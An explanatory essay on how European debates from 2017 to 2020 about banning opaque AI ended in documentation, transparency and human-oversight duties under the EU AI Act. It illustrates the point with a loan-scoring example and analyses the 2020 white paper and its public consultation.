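# How European proposals to ban opaque AI became documentation and transparency duties

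## Opaque AI and the ways a law can respond to it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 European Union law, sets duties for the makers and users of AI systems according to the danger a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. Between about 2017 and 2020, before the Act was drafted, European experts, politicians and journalists discussed banning the use, in areas such as credit, policing and medicine, of AI systems that people cannot understand. The Act contains no such ban. For the uses it lists as high-risk, it requires technical documentation, logs, instructions and human oversight (arrangements that let a person monitor and override a system), and it gives some of the people affected a right to an explanation.

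Loose wording makes this history hard to follow. A "ban" may be something an expert recommended, a newspaper reported or a legal text contained, and the three do not always match. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, a review of EU, US and British policy documents, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) found that even the people who write AI standards have no agreed definition of the technical terms "explainability" and "interpretability".

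### Why people cannot follow a system

When a bank's software rejects a credit card application, the applicant usually has no way to learn how the system reached its decision. The bank or its supplier may be keeping the workings secret, the applicant may be able to see them but lack the training to understand them, or the model may be too complicated for even its builders to follow.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term "black box" both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company owns and hides. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, is a black box only in the second sense. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could follow the formula if they had it. The secrecy still does harm,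 because a defendant who cannot see the formula cannot tell whether a data-entry mistake affected the score. Each score depends on more than 130 entries, and if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake.

A statute or a court order can end secrecy, and an applicant who lacks expertise can ask someone with the training or get a plain-language explanation from the bank. Only complexity survives full disclosure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* explains, a machine-learning system extracts patterns from data, and the programmer does not really know which patterns it has used. Publishing every number in such a model would not reveal them to the company's engineers or the public. Some philosophers suspect that there is also a "deep" opacity, which no method could remove even in principle.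 The term "opaque system" (or "black box") is therefore best kept for an AI system whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access. By that definition, COMPAS is secret but probably not opaque.

### One loan application, two models

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a €10,000 loan. Under the Act, the bank is the deployer because it uses the scoring model in its work, and the software firm that developed and sold the model is the provider. The model is at first a points table, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60.

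| Fact about the applicant | Points available | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Same job for two years or more | 20 | 20 |
| Net income above €2,000 a month | 20 | 20 |
| Debt repayments below 30% of income | 25 | 0 |
| No missed payment in the past two years | 25 | 0 |
| Customer of the bank for three years or more | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

She earns €2,300 a month, pays €828 (36%) towards existing debts, and missed a payment fourteen months ago. The bank refuses her the loan. With the table in front of her, she can work out why in a minute or so. She scores zero on two rows, and the other three can add up to at most 50. Either zero alone would not have led to a refusal, because she would then have 75. She can therefore cut her repayments by €140 a month, or wait until the missed payment is more than two years old. If the missed payment was a clerical error by the bank, she can point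 that out and get the loan now.

The table is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, described a strict test he called simulatability, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, said publicly that it trained its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much as the table does. Lipton notes that FICO cited interpretability as a reason for this choice.

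Readable models also let outsiders apply their own knowledge. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalled showing Colorado judges a decision tree, a chart of successive yes-or-no questions, about delays in criminal cases. One branch showed longer delays in one district than in the rest, and on the way out Breiman overheard one judge tell another that this was no surprise.

Suppose the bank now replaces the table with an ensemble of 3,000 such trees. The provider's software grows each tree with some random variation, using 80 facts from the applicant's file. Each tree leads through six questions to a vote for "repay" or "default", and the majority decides. In her case, 1,380 trees vote "repay" and 1,620 vote "default", so the bank refuses her again.

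Suppose the bank then discloses everything. She receives 3,000 charts, each as readable as the one the judges saw. To retrace her refusal she would have to answer 18,000 questions, and she would then know the vote count but not the reason for it. She could not easily tell whether smaller debts would have helped, because a lower debt ratio changes the vote in some trees, changes it only for people with a long job history in others, and plays no part in the rest. Breiman, who favoured forests for their accuracy, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests of even a hundred trees an F.

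The same complaint has a mathematical version. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how much computation it takes to answer precise questions about a prediction. One such question is whether a given set of facts fixes the result whatever the other facts are, which is the check the applicant made on her two zeros. For a single tree or a single linear model, such as the points table, a computer can always answer quickly. For an ensemble, the problem is coNP-complete. This means that no method is fast on every case, provided that P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Checking every combination of the 78 remaining facts in her file would mean about 3 × 10²³ cases, even if each fact were a plain yes or no.

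Bassan and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains even when every tree has a small fixed size, although using only a few trees does help. With linear models, an ensemble of just two is already hard. These results describe how hard the problem is for a computer in the worst case, so a particular bank's forest might be easier, and they do not measure what a human reader understands. But they do support the common view that the trouble comes from combining models, each of which may be clear by itself.

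So a lawmaker cannot separate interpretable models from opaque ones by listing types of model. Lipton notes that a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that what counts as a "reasonable" time for stepping through a model is subjective. A five-row points table passes that test and a 500-row table probably fails it, but nobody has set the cutoff. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

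The bank can keep its forest and still give the applicant an explanation. After the refusal, a separate program can run altered versions of her application through the forest and report that she would have got the loan with €140 less in monthly repayments. This is an after-the-fact explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces once the output exists. The bank can confirm this one by running the altered application. The explanation omits every other change that would have worked, and it doesn't show whether the same change would help her neighbour.

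Other methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the forest, and the imitation can be wrong. Rudin argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, the bank could use it instead. An imitation can also produce the same outputs as the original for different reasons. Race correlates with age and criminal record in American arrest data, so a simple imitation of a rearrest model might attribute a prediction to the defendant's race even if the original model never used race. Lipton is more relaxed about explanations of this general kind, because people explain their own decisions without revealing how their brains work, and listeners still learn something useful. Experimenters have since studied how often automated explanations mislead people.

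A documentation duty legally requires the provider to record how it built, trained and tested a system, mainly for the benefit of authorities. The provider of the forest can comply in full. Its file might describe the 400,000 past loans in the training data and give an error rate of 6% overall and 9% for applicants under 25. An inspector could learn from this that the forest is less accurate for applicants under 25. A points table alone would not show such a difference. But the applicant does not see the file, and it contains nothing about her.

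"Transparency" causes the most trouble, because computer scientists and lawyers use it differently. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared explainable AI with EU law in *Get Your Act Together*. Computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, close to interpretability. Lawyers apply it to the whole relation between a system and its users, developers and wider society, and value it as a means to other ends, such as holding someone to account. A transparency duty in the legal sense is a duty to give information about a system to those who use it or are affected by it. The bank could satisfy such a duty with a two-page leaflet without making the forest any less opaque. Gyevnar and colleagues attribute some of computer scientists' criticism of the Act to this mismatch.

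### From a ban to a notice

A legislator who worries about the forest has at least six possible responses, which run here from the strictest to the mildest.

| The law requires | The consequence for the lender | The consequence for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No opaque systems in lending | The bank gives up the forest | A loan officer or a simpler model decides |
| Interpretable models | The bank uses the points table or something as easy to follow | Someone can show her the 50 points and the two zeros |
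| Reasons for each decision | The bank keeps the forest and adds an explanation | A letter gives her debt ratio as the main reason |
| Information that helps the deployer read outputs | The provider writes instructions for bank staff | An officer who knows that 1,380 votes is a near miss may look again |
| Documentation for authorities | The provider keeps a technical file | She gains nothing directly unless an authority investigates |
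| Notice that AI is in use | The bank adds a sentence to its form | She knows that software scored her |

The difference between the two strictest rules depends on how they are drafted. An unconditional duty to use interpretable models excludes the forest, as a ban does, but a conditional duty may allow it. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Under that rule, the bank must switch to the points table if it predicts defaults as well as the forest does, and may otherwise keep the forest. Rudin's weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The bank could still choose the forest, but others could see how much accuracy it gained by doing so.

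A strict rule does more harm if simple models are less accurate than complex ones, and researchers disagree about how often they are. Rudin, who has worked on criminal justice, power grids and financial risk, holds that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, as loan files do. Breiman thought accuracy and simplicity were in conflict, and graded random forests A+ for prediction and single decision trees B. If Breiman is right about lending, a ban would mean more bad loans or more refusals of applicants who would have repaid. Rudin concedes that even the conditional rule could drive companies away from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

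A duty to give reasons avoids that problem but creates another, because the bank can send a letter whether or not the reasons in it are any good. Rudin points out that existing European data-protection law leaves unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Lipton wondered how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and had not merely placated the recipient. A right to explanation, meaning an affected person's legal claim to learn how an automated system contributed to a decision, could even make matters worse. Gyevnar and colleagues relay a warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that lenders might carry on with low-quality automated decisions so long as everyone gets "some" explanation, even one that is useless for challenging the outcome. The letter helps the applicant if lowering her debts really does get her the loan, or if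 it names a fact she can dispute.

Under the three mildest rules, she depends much more on a loan officer who reads the instructions and has time to act on them, or on an authority that opens the file. A legislator can require several of these rules at once, and the Act combines documentation and information for deployers with a limited right to explanation.

### How the EU makes a law, and which parts of it bind

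How much weight a demand carries depends on the document that contains it, and EU lawmaking produces a long series of documents before any is binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally starts the process. It may publish a white paper, a policy document that sets out options and has no legal force, and invite comments in a public consultation. Its staff then prepare an impact assessment, which compares the likely effects of the options. The Commission's proposal follows and is the first text drafted as a law. An agreement between the EU institutions, reproduced in Law Insider's *Legislative Instruments Sample Clauses*, requires the Commission to account for the scope and results of any consultation and impact assessment it has carried out.

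The European Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law but cannot propose one itself. Once the Commission has made a proposal, Parliament decides what amendments it wants, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agrees its own position. Negotiators for both then meet with the Commission in three-way talks called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must each adopt the resulting text. For AI, Nannini and colleagues trace this process from a Commission communication in 2018 through the white paper of February 2020, the proposal of April 2021 and the first committee amendments in April 2022 to negotiations between the institutions in 2023. A ban could be dropped at any of these stages, or be debated publicly for years without ever reaching a proposal.

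The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all member states, according to the treaty wording reprinted in the Jean Monnet Program's *Teaching Material*. However, not every sentence in it is binding. Under the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* for legislative drafters, the articles form the legislative part of an act. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the reasons for the main provisions and must not contain rules of their own. Judges consult recitals mainly to establish the purpose of an ambiguously worded article.

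The European Court of Justice clarified the limits of recitals in *Nilsson & Ors* (1998). Swedish authorities had prosecuted three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed the authorities regarded as carrying a genetic defect. An article of an EU directive forbade member states to obstruct the use of bulls that another member state had accepted after the proper tests. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble, which includes the recitals, nevertheless left room for national exceptions. The European Court of Justice answered that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's actual provisions.

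The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, explicitly mentions an explanation of an automated decision only in Recital 71, as Gyevnar and colleagues observe. Its articles give people a right to contest certain automated decisions and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have argued ever since over whether those articles amount to a right to an explanation, because the recital can help a court interpret the articles but cannot create the right by itself.

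## What the early drafts and the 2020 white paper proposed

In February 2017, fifteen months before the General Data Protection Regulation began to apply, the European Parliament asked for more than the regulation's "meaningful information about the logic involved". In paragraph 12 of its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), Parliament said it should always be possible to supply the rationale for a decision made with the help of AI that substantially affects someone's life. Parliament also said that the system's computations must always be reducible "to a form comprehensible by humans", and that advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to the robot's decisions.

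The phrase "black box" can mislead anyone who searches the early texts for it. Parliament was asking engineers to install a recorder like the one in an aircraft, not to get rid of opaque systems.

The demand about computations comes much closer to a ban, but how close depends on the word "reduce". If it means that a person must be able to follow the actual calculation, the bank's forest of 3,000 trees fails, and a binding rule in these words would have forced the bank to return to its points table. If a simplification is enough, the provider could satisfy the rule with a small model that imitates the forest and keep the forest itself in use. Paragraph 12 contains no test for choosing between these readings and no penalty for a system that fails.

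The sentence was also not binding. Parliament was using its treaty power to ask the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots. In an annex, it recommended that the directive cover a common definition of smart robots, a register, compulsory insurance backed by a fund, and access to source code and input data for people investigating an accident. Access to the code would end secrecy but would not make the forest easier to follow.

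These recommendations do not call for comprehensible computations. The nearest equivalent is in a charter at the end of the annex, which the Commission was to "take into account". The charter includes a model licence under which designers should make sure that others can reconstruct a robot's decision steps, and should develop tracing tools that help to explain its behaviour, "even if limited". That wording is weaker than the "always" in paragraph 12, and the licence was the part meant for the people who would draft the law.

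### The expert group's red lines

In 2018 the Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. Much of what outsiders know about the group's arguments comes from *No red lines*, an article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members. AlgorithmWatch published the article in English.

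By one count, 23 of the group's members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations, industry had 26 members, or half the group. Ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four members were experts in ethics. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal analysis, puts industry's share at two-thirds. The figure of half is probably more reliable because it is based on a headcount.

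One of the four ethicists was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", meaning things that nobody should do with AI in Europe under any circumstances. They held several workshops. Klöver and Fanta give four examples of what they came up with:

- research on autonomous weapons
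- the scoring of citizens, as practised in China
- automated identification of individuals by facial recognition
- AI systems that operate in disguise

A one-line notice that people are dealing with a machine stops an AI system from passing as human, but it does not make an opaque system easier to understand.

Klöver and Fanta present these four only as examples, and AI that people can no longer understand may well have been on the list too. Metzinger certainly cared about the subject. In an April 2019 article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he wrote that the group's final guidelines glossed over difficult problems, and gave "explainability" as his example. If he and Bergmann did include opaque AI, theirs is the clearest case of experts proposing a ban during this period, although it would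 have been a proposal by two members to fifty others, for a document with no legal force.

In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche*, Metzinger looked back on the group and named two disappointments in particular. The Commission had ignored his call for a chair in applied AI ethics at every European university, and its draft law left out autonomous weapons, so opacity does not seem to have been the main dispute.

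The red lines were later dropped. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document, and the word "non-negotiable" was removed too. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a critical study of ethics programmes in the technology industry, attributes the removal to industry members who wanted a "positive vision" for AI, but it relies on Metzinger's account. A second witness, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also a member, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists. Both witnesses were on the losing side of the argument, and the winners' reasons are largely missing.

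Academics, as well as industry, pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including systems that might develop consciousness or their own morality. It was reduced to a footnote after the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, reported that their work did not make it into the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment, but agreed with him that the guidelines were still the best document of their kind in the world.

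### What the guidelines did about black boxes

The group had released a draft for comment on 18 December 2018, and its wording was already mild. The Shift News, a Maltese news site, reported that the draft listed identification, citizen scoring and killer robots as "critical concerns". According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019), the draft provided for an opt-out from scoring. An opt-out falls well short of a ban because it allows scoring to continue. On weapons, the draft supported an earlier Parliament resolution that called for "meaningful human control" over their critical functions.

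According to Klöver and Fanta, the group's final version of April 2019 wrote of "concerns" and "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh up and document. Transparency was one of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The most important sentence for opaque systems states that "it should be possible to demand an explanation of the decision-making process" of any AI that has a decisive impact on people's lives.

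Two years earlier, Parliament had wanted machines whose computations people can comprehend. The expert group instead wanted the people affected to be able to ask for an explanation, which didn't require changing the machine. Under the guidelines, the bank could keep its forest model and explain its decision to the applicant afterwards. The group also acknowledged that developers can make algorithms easier to explain, but that this makes them somewhat less accurate.

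When nobody can explain a result, the guidelines appear to accept substitutes, chiefly traceability (records from which others can reconstruct how the result came about) and auditability (access for outsiders who check the system). If so, the shift from requiring explanations to requiring documentation began with the Commission's advisers, ten months before the white paper. It was a practical choice, because strictly requiring explanations would have excluded systems for which no reliable method of explanation existed. Sabine Theresia Köszegi, a professor at TU Wien, told Klöver and Fanta that the group's work had above all made clear how much research explainability still needed. But traceability records, like the provider's technical file, would not tell the applicant why the model's output led to her rejection.

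Companies faced no legal consequences for ignoring the guidelines. Metzinger told the two journalists that Europe needed rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised".

The same 52 people, half of them from industry, took a bolder position when they finished their policy recommendations in June 2019, about two months after publishing guidelines without red lines. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that they had come out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens. The article did not list opaque systems among their targets.

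### Germany's five levels and the leaked draft

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a group of 16 experts set up by the justice and interior ministries in 2018, recommended sorting AI systems into five levels of risk. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes this proposal in one sentence, as a scale running from no regulation for the most innocuous systems to "a complete ban" for the most dangerous.

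So an official German body did propose banning some AI systems, and the Commission knew of it. But the German scale ranked systems by how dangerous they were, so opacity would count only to the extent that it made a system more dangerous, for instance by hiding errors from the people in charge. A transparent points table that decided who received emergency medical care could rank far above an opaque program that recommended films. The Commission cited the German plan, along with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme, mainly as evidence that the single market would break up into national rules if the EU did nothing.

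A draft of the white paper that leaked in January 2020 also contained a widely discussed option to temporarily ban facial recognition in public places. The Commission dropped that option from the final text, published on 19 February, and instead promised "a broad European debate" on the circumstances, if any, that might justify identifying people remotely in public.

The leak can cause confusion because the Commission did once consider banning a kind of AI, facial recognition, that is often opaque. But people who object to cameras that identify everyone in a square object to what the system does, and would object just as much if the software were easy to understand. The same is true of citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, which also appeared repeatedly on lists of proposed bans. A ban on opaque AI would instead have depended on how a system works, so it would have applied to an opaque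 system making a loan decision that a clerk could lawfully make by hand.

### How the white paper dealt with opacity

The word "ban" occurs only once in the 26-page white paper, in a sentence about Germany. The European Commission discussed opacity at several points in section 5, which outlines a possible law, and treated it mainly as a problem of proof.

Suppose the applicant suspects that the forest gave her a lower score because she is a woman. EU law already forbids sex discrimination in access to services, so she does not need a new right. But she cannot show what happened, and an inspector might not be able to either. The Commission said that AI's opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour make existing law hard to enforce. It also asked for views on whether to ease the burden of proof for people who claim compensation for harm caused by an AI system. On this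 view of the problem, it is enough to ensure that evidence exists, and there is no obvious reason to ban opaque systems.

The new duties would have applied only to high-risk uses. A use would generally count as high-risk if it was in a sector where serious risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment scheduler would meet the first condition but usually not the second. Recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) would count as high-risk in any sector.

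The Commission did not include banking among its examples of risky sectors, although it left room to add uses that affect consumers. The applicant's bank might therefore have had no new duties, but it could have volunteered to meet the requirements and earned a quality label. The table shows how the six kinds of requirement the Commission proposed would have applied to the forest if lending had been listed.

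| Requirement | What the Commission suggested | What it would mean for the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data broad and representative enough to prevent danger and unlawful discrimination | The provider checks that the 400,000 past loans include enough women and young borrowers |
| Records | Descriptions of the data and of the programming and training methods, and sometimes the data themselves | The provider keeps a file and shows it to authorities on request |
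| Information | The system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy, and notice to people who are dealing with a machine | The bank learns that the forest is wrong in 6% of cases |
| Robustness and accuracy | Reproducible results, honest accuracy figures and resistance to errors and attacks | The same application must produce the same votes every time |
| Human oversight | Review before or after a decision, live monitoring, or limits built in at the design stage | A loan officer can look at the refusal again |
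| Remote biometric identification | Special conditions, to follow the public debate | Nothing |

The forest could meet all six requirements without becoming any easier to follow. An authority might also have to inspect it before the bank could use it, because the Commission wanted a prior conformity assessment, an official check that could cover the algorithms and the training data. This check would not by itself ban opaque systems, because inspectors would be checking against the six requirements, and none of those obliges a provider to build a system that people can follow. If a system failed, the Commission expected the provider to correct the fault, for example by retraining it on better data.

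Record-keeping was the Commission's most direct answer to opacity. The Commission said records were needed because of the "complexity and opacity of many AI systems", and expected them to help authorities trace and verify problematic decisions. In some cases they would. For example, if the training data contained hardly any loans to women, an inspector could see this in the records and would have good grounds to look further. A note on what the provider had trained the model to optimise could be just as revealing.

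But the records on the Commission's list cover how the provider built, trained and tested the system, and don't include a log of what it later did with a particular person's application. An investigator could use them to study how the forest was built but might find no record of this applicant's refusal. The recorder Parliament proposed in 2017 would have stored every transaction and the logic behind it, so an investigator could at least have recovered the 1,620 votes for "default" in her case.

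The white paper's six requirements also leave out a proposal from the expert group's voluntary guidelines, that people should be able to demand an explanation. The information duty covers the system as a whole, and the Commission thought it important above all for deployers. For facts about an individual automated decision, the Commission referred readers to the General Data Protection Regulation in a footnote.

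The Commission chose these requirements partly because of the trial run of the expert group's guidelines, in which more than 350 organisations tested its checklist in the second half of 2019. According to the Commission's summary of their feedback, existing law already reflected a number of the group's requirements, but in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The white paper discussed interpretability itself in a separate part, on research. It observed that machine learning offers only limited interpretability, and suggested that combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which people write the rules, might make results easier to explain. The Commission was treating interpretability as something for scientists to improve, so it would have been odd to make it a condition of sale straight away.

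### The ban that *Science* reported

On the day the white paper came out, Wallace gave a quite different account in a *Science* news report, *Europe plans to strictly regulate high-risk AI technology*. Wallace wrote that the Commission would draft new laws, "including a ban on 'black box' AI systems that humans can't ...", to govern high-risk uses such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The report added that the proposals were not final, that the public had 12 weeks to comment and that Parliament and national governments would have to approve any law.

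The white paper's requirement for human oversight comes closest to a ban on opaque AI, and could be used to argue for one. If a person must check a system's output before it takes effect, and nobody can interpret that output, then the check is worthless and the system cannot lawfully operate. This argument is fair for some uses. The European Commission suggested that only a human might be allowed to reject an application for social security benefits, and an official who signs whatever the software recommends has not really made that decision.

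But the Commission understood oversight much more broadly than that, and several of its examples involve no interpretation of the model. In one, an AI system may reject a credit card application by itself if a human can review the rejection afterwards. That applicant is in almost the same position as the loan applicant, and the bank keeps its system. For driverless cars, which Wallace mentioned, the Commission's examples are a stop button, which a passenger can press without knowing how the car recognises pedestrians, and a rule that the car must stop when visibility is poor.

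Wallace may have been relying on a strict reading of "oversight" or on something said at the press conference where Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the plan. The ban appeared only in the news report, not in the document, and even the news report limited it to high-risk uses.

Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and another member of the expert group, apparently did not see a ban in the white paper either. Two months after its publication, they assessed it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, for Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had written it without direct input from the group, whose members had learned of it from the press. They rated the prior conformity assessments highest among its strengths, and criticized failings such as the crude division into high and low risk and the silence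 on autonomous weapons. They did not mention a promise to ban black boxes, which would have belonged among the strengths, or a decision to abandon such a ban, which would have been a failing.

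## What the 2020 consultation shows, and what it could not show

Along with the white paper, the European Commission published an online questionnaire open to companies, public bodies and private citizens inside and outside the EU. People who had read in *Science* about a ban on black-box AI could use it to say whether they wanted one. The Commission accepted answers from 19 February to 14 June 2020, two weeks longer than it had first announced.

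The Commission counted 1,215 people and organisations that filled in the form. Citizens sent 406 of the replies, companies and business associations 352, and civil society groups 160. The rest came from universities, public authorities and others. *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (Wahl, 2020) gives a total of more than 1,250 contributions, which probably includes organisations that sent a paper without answering the questions.

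These respondents were self-selected and had to hear of the consultation and work through a 15-page form, so the results describe people and groups with a strong interest in AI policy and may not hold for Europeans in general. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also partly coordinated their replies on how authorities should check compliance, according to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which was written for the Commission.

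Some 78% of respondents rated the possibility that AI may take actions nobody can explain as an important or very important concern. The Commission also listed six requirements that a future law might impose, and between 83% and 91% of respondents backed each of them. These results could be read as support for strict rules against opaque systems, but they cannot show whether respondents wanted the ban that Wallace had reported, because the Commission never asked about one.

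### A concern with no remedy to match

In the European Commission's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), respondents scored six concerns, and later six possible requirements, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The table pairs each concern with the requirements that most closely address it.

| Concern on the form | Closest requirement on the form |
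|---|---|
| AI may endanger safety | Robustness and accuracy; clear liability and safety rules |
| AI may breach fundamental rights | Human oversight, and most of the others in part |
| AI may lead to discriminatory outcomes | Quality of training data |
| AI may take actions whose rationale nobody can explain | None directly; information on the system's purpose and nature comes nearest |
| AI may make it harder for victims to obtain compensation | Clear liability and safety rules; record-keeping |
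| AI is not always accurate | Robustness and accuracy |

Five of these requirements came straight from the white paper. The Commission moved the white paper's sixth requirement, on remote biometric identification, to a separate question and replaced it with liability and safety rules. Respondents could therefore rate the importance of the Commission's ideas, but not of ideas it had left out, such as a duty to use interpretable models, a right to an explanation or a ban on opaque systems.

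A general leaflet about the bank's forest would satisfy a requirement for "information on the purpose and the nature of AI systems", though the phrase may sound like a demand for explanations. Someone who wanted only that leaflet would have given the requirement a 5. Someone who wanted the bank to give up the forest would quite possibly have given it a 5 too, as the nearest option on the list. The results don't show which of the two a respondent wanted.

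The Commission did offer a ban elsewhere on the form. The answers to the question about biometric identification in public places ranged from no further rules to the view that such systems "should never be allowed in publicly accessible spaces". One answer in between was to wait until the EU had specific rules in place. The Commission could easily have included a ban on black boxes if it had planned one. The fact that it did not is further evidence that it had no such plan in early 2020, despite what *Science* had reported.

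People who cared about opacity could still raise it in their own words. They could name other concerns, suggest ways to check compliance or describe the use of AI that worried them most, usually in at most 500 characters (about 80 words). They could also upload a document. Renda and colleagues reviewed 6,667 of these free-text answers. When respondents named their most worrying use, 41 mentioned autonomous weapons, 34 biometric identification, and 28 infrastructure such as electricity and water. The Commission had asked for an "application or use", and opacity is neither, so it is unsurprising that it does not lead this list.

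Even as a measure of worry, the 78% is hard to interpret, because respondents may have been thinking of an opaque model or only of a bank that refuses to give reasons. According to Wahl, a larger share, 90%, feared violations of fundamental rights.

Respondents also didn't have to consider trade-offs when giving their scores. They could give everything a 5, and many must have come close, given how high and how close together the results for the six requirements are. But a ban on opaque systems might reduce accuracy. To measure support for a ban, the Commission would have had to ask something like whether a bank may use a model that nobody can understand if it makes fewer mistakes than one that people can understand. Respondents who gave unexplained actions a high score could have answered either way.

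Support for a ban among the survey's respondents was probably no higher than 78%, and could have been anywhere below that, because someone who did not think unexplained actions were an important concern is unlikely to have wanted to outlaw the systems that take them.

### How far business differed from everyone else

In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, the political scientists Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) used the same scores to compare what companies and other organisations wanted. They started with 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505 organisations.

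The average of an organisation's six scores for concerns measured how worried it was about AI, and the average of its six scores for requirements measured how strict a law it wanted. The study then compared types of organisation with a regression, a statistical method that here amounts to estimating an average for each type and how certain that average is. Some organisations did not answer every question, so the comparisons use 411 organisations for concern and 427 for strictness.

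| Type of organisation | Number in the sample | Concern (1–5) | Strictness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Trade unions, public authorities and others | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted less regulation, and the differences in concern are too large to be explained by chance. Still, companies and business associations on average scored the proposed requirements above 4 ("important"). Tallberg and colleagues conclude that all kinds of organisations supported regulation, and that companies gave more weight to leaving room for innovation.

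The differences were wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector, which the researchers measured with an index of investment, start-ups and listed companies. Their model predicts that a business's concern score falls from about 4.1 in a country at the bottom of the index to 3.8 in one at the top, and its strictness score from 4.4 to 4.1. They had expected this pattern, reasoning that companies in such countries have more to gain from a European market and that other groups there have already seen more of the harm. The replies fit that explanation but don't test it directly, since nobody asked respondents about their motives.

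Averaging the scores for all six concerns can hide what an organisation thinks about opaque systems. Suppose one organisation gives unexplained actions a 5 and each of the other five concerns a 4. Another gives unexplained actions a 1, one other concern a 4 and the remaining four a 5. Both average 4.17, although the first thinks unexplained actions are very important and the second thinks they don't matter at all. Tallberg and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating the comparison for each question separately, and the results were very similar. So companies probably did worry less than others about unexplained actions.

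No such check can fix the measure of strictness, which covers only six requirements: data, records, information, accuracy, oversight and liability. An organisation that gave all six a 5 already had the highest possible score, so wanting opaque systems off the market as well could not raise it. NGOs, with an average of 4.72, were close to that maximum. A company could also favour all six requirements while selling an opaque model, such as a forest of 3,000 decision trees.

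The researchers were cautious about applying their results to organisations that had not taken part. A quarter of their sample (129 organisations) gave an address in Belgium, where many groups keep an office to lobby the EU. They also left out private citizens, the largest group of respondents in the Commission's count, because they were studying organisations.

### The union that asked for a prohibition

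Respondents could ask for something the Commission had not listed only in their written comments, and at least one proposed a ban there. Tallberg and colleagues quote a body they call the All European Trade Union, probably industriAll, a European federation of unions in manufacturing, mining and energy. It wanted the law to require machine-learning software to be explainable if it makes decisions about people, especially workers, or is part of a safety-critical system. If the software was not explainable, the law should "prohibit its use".

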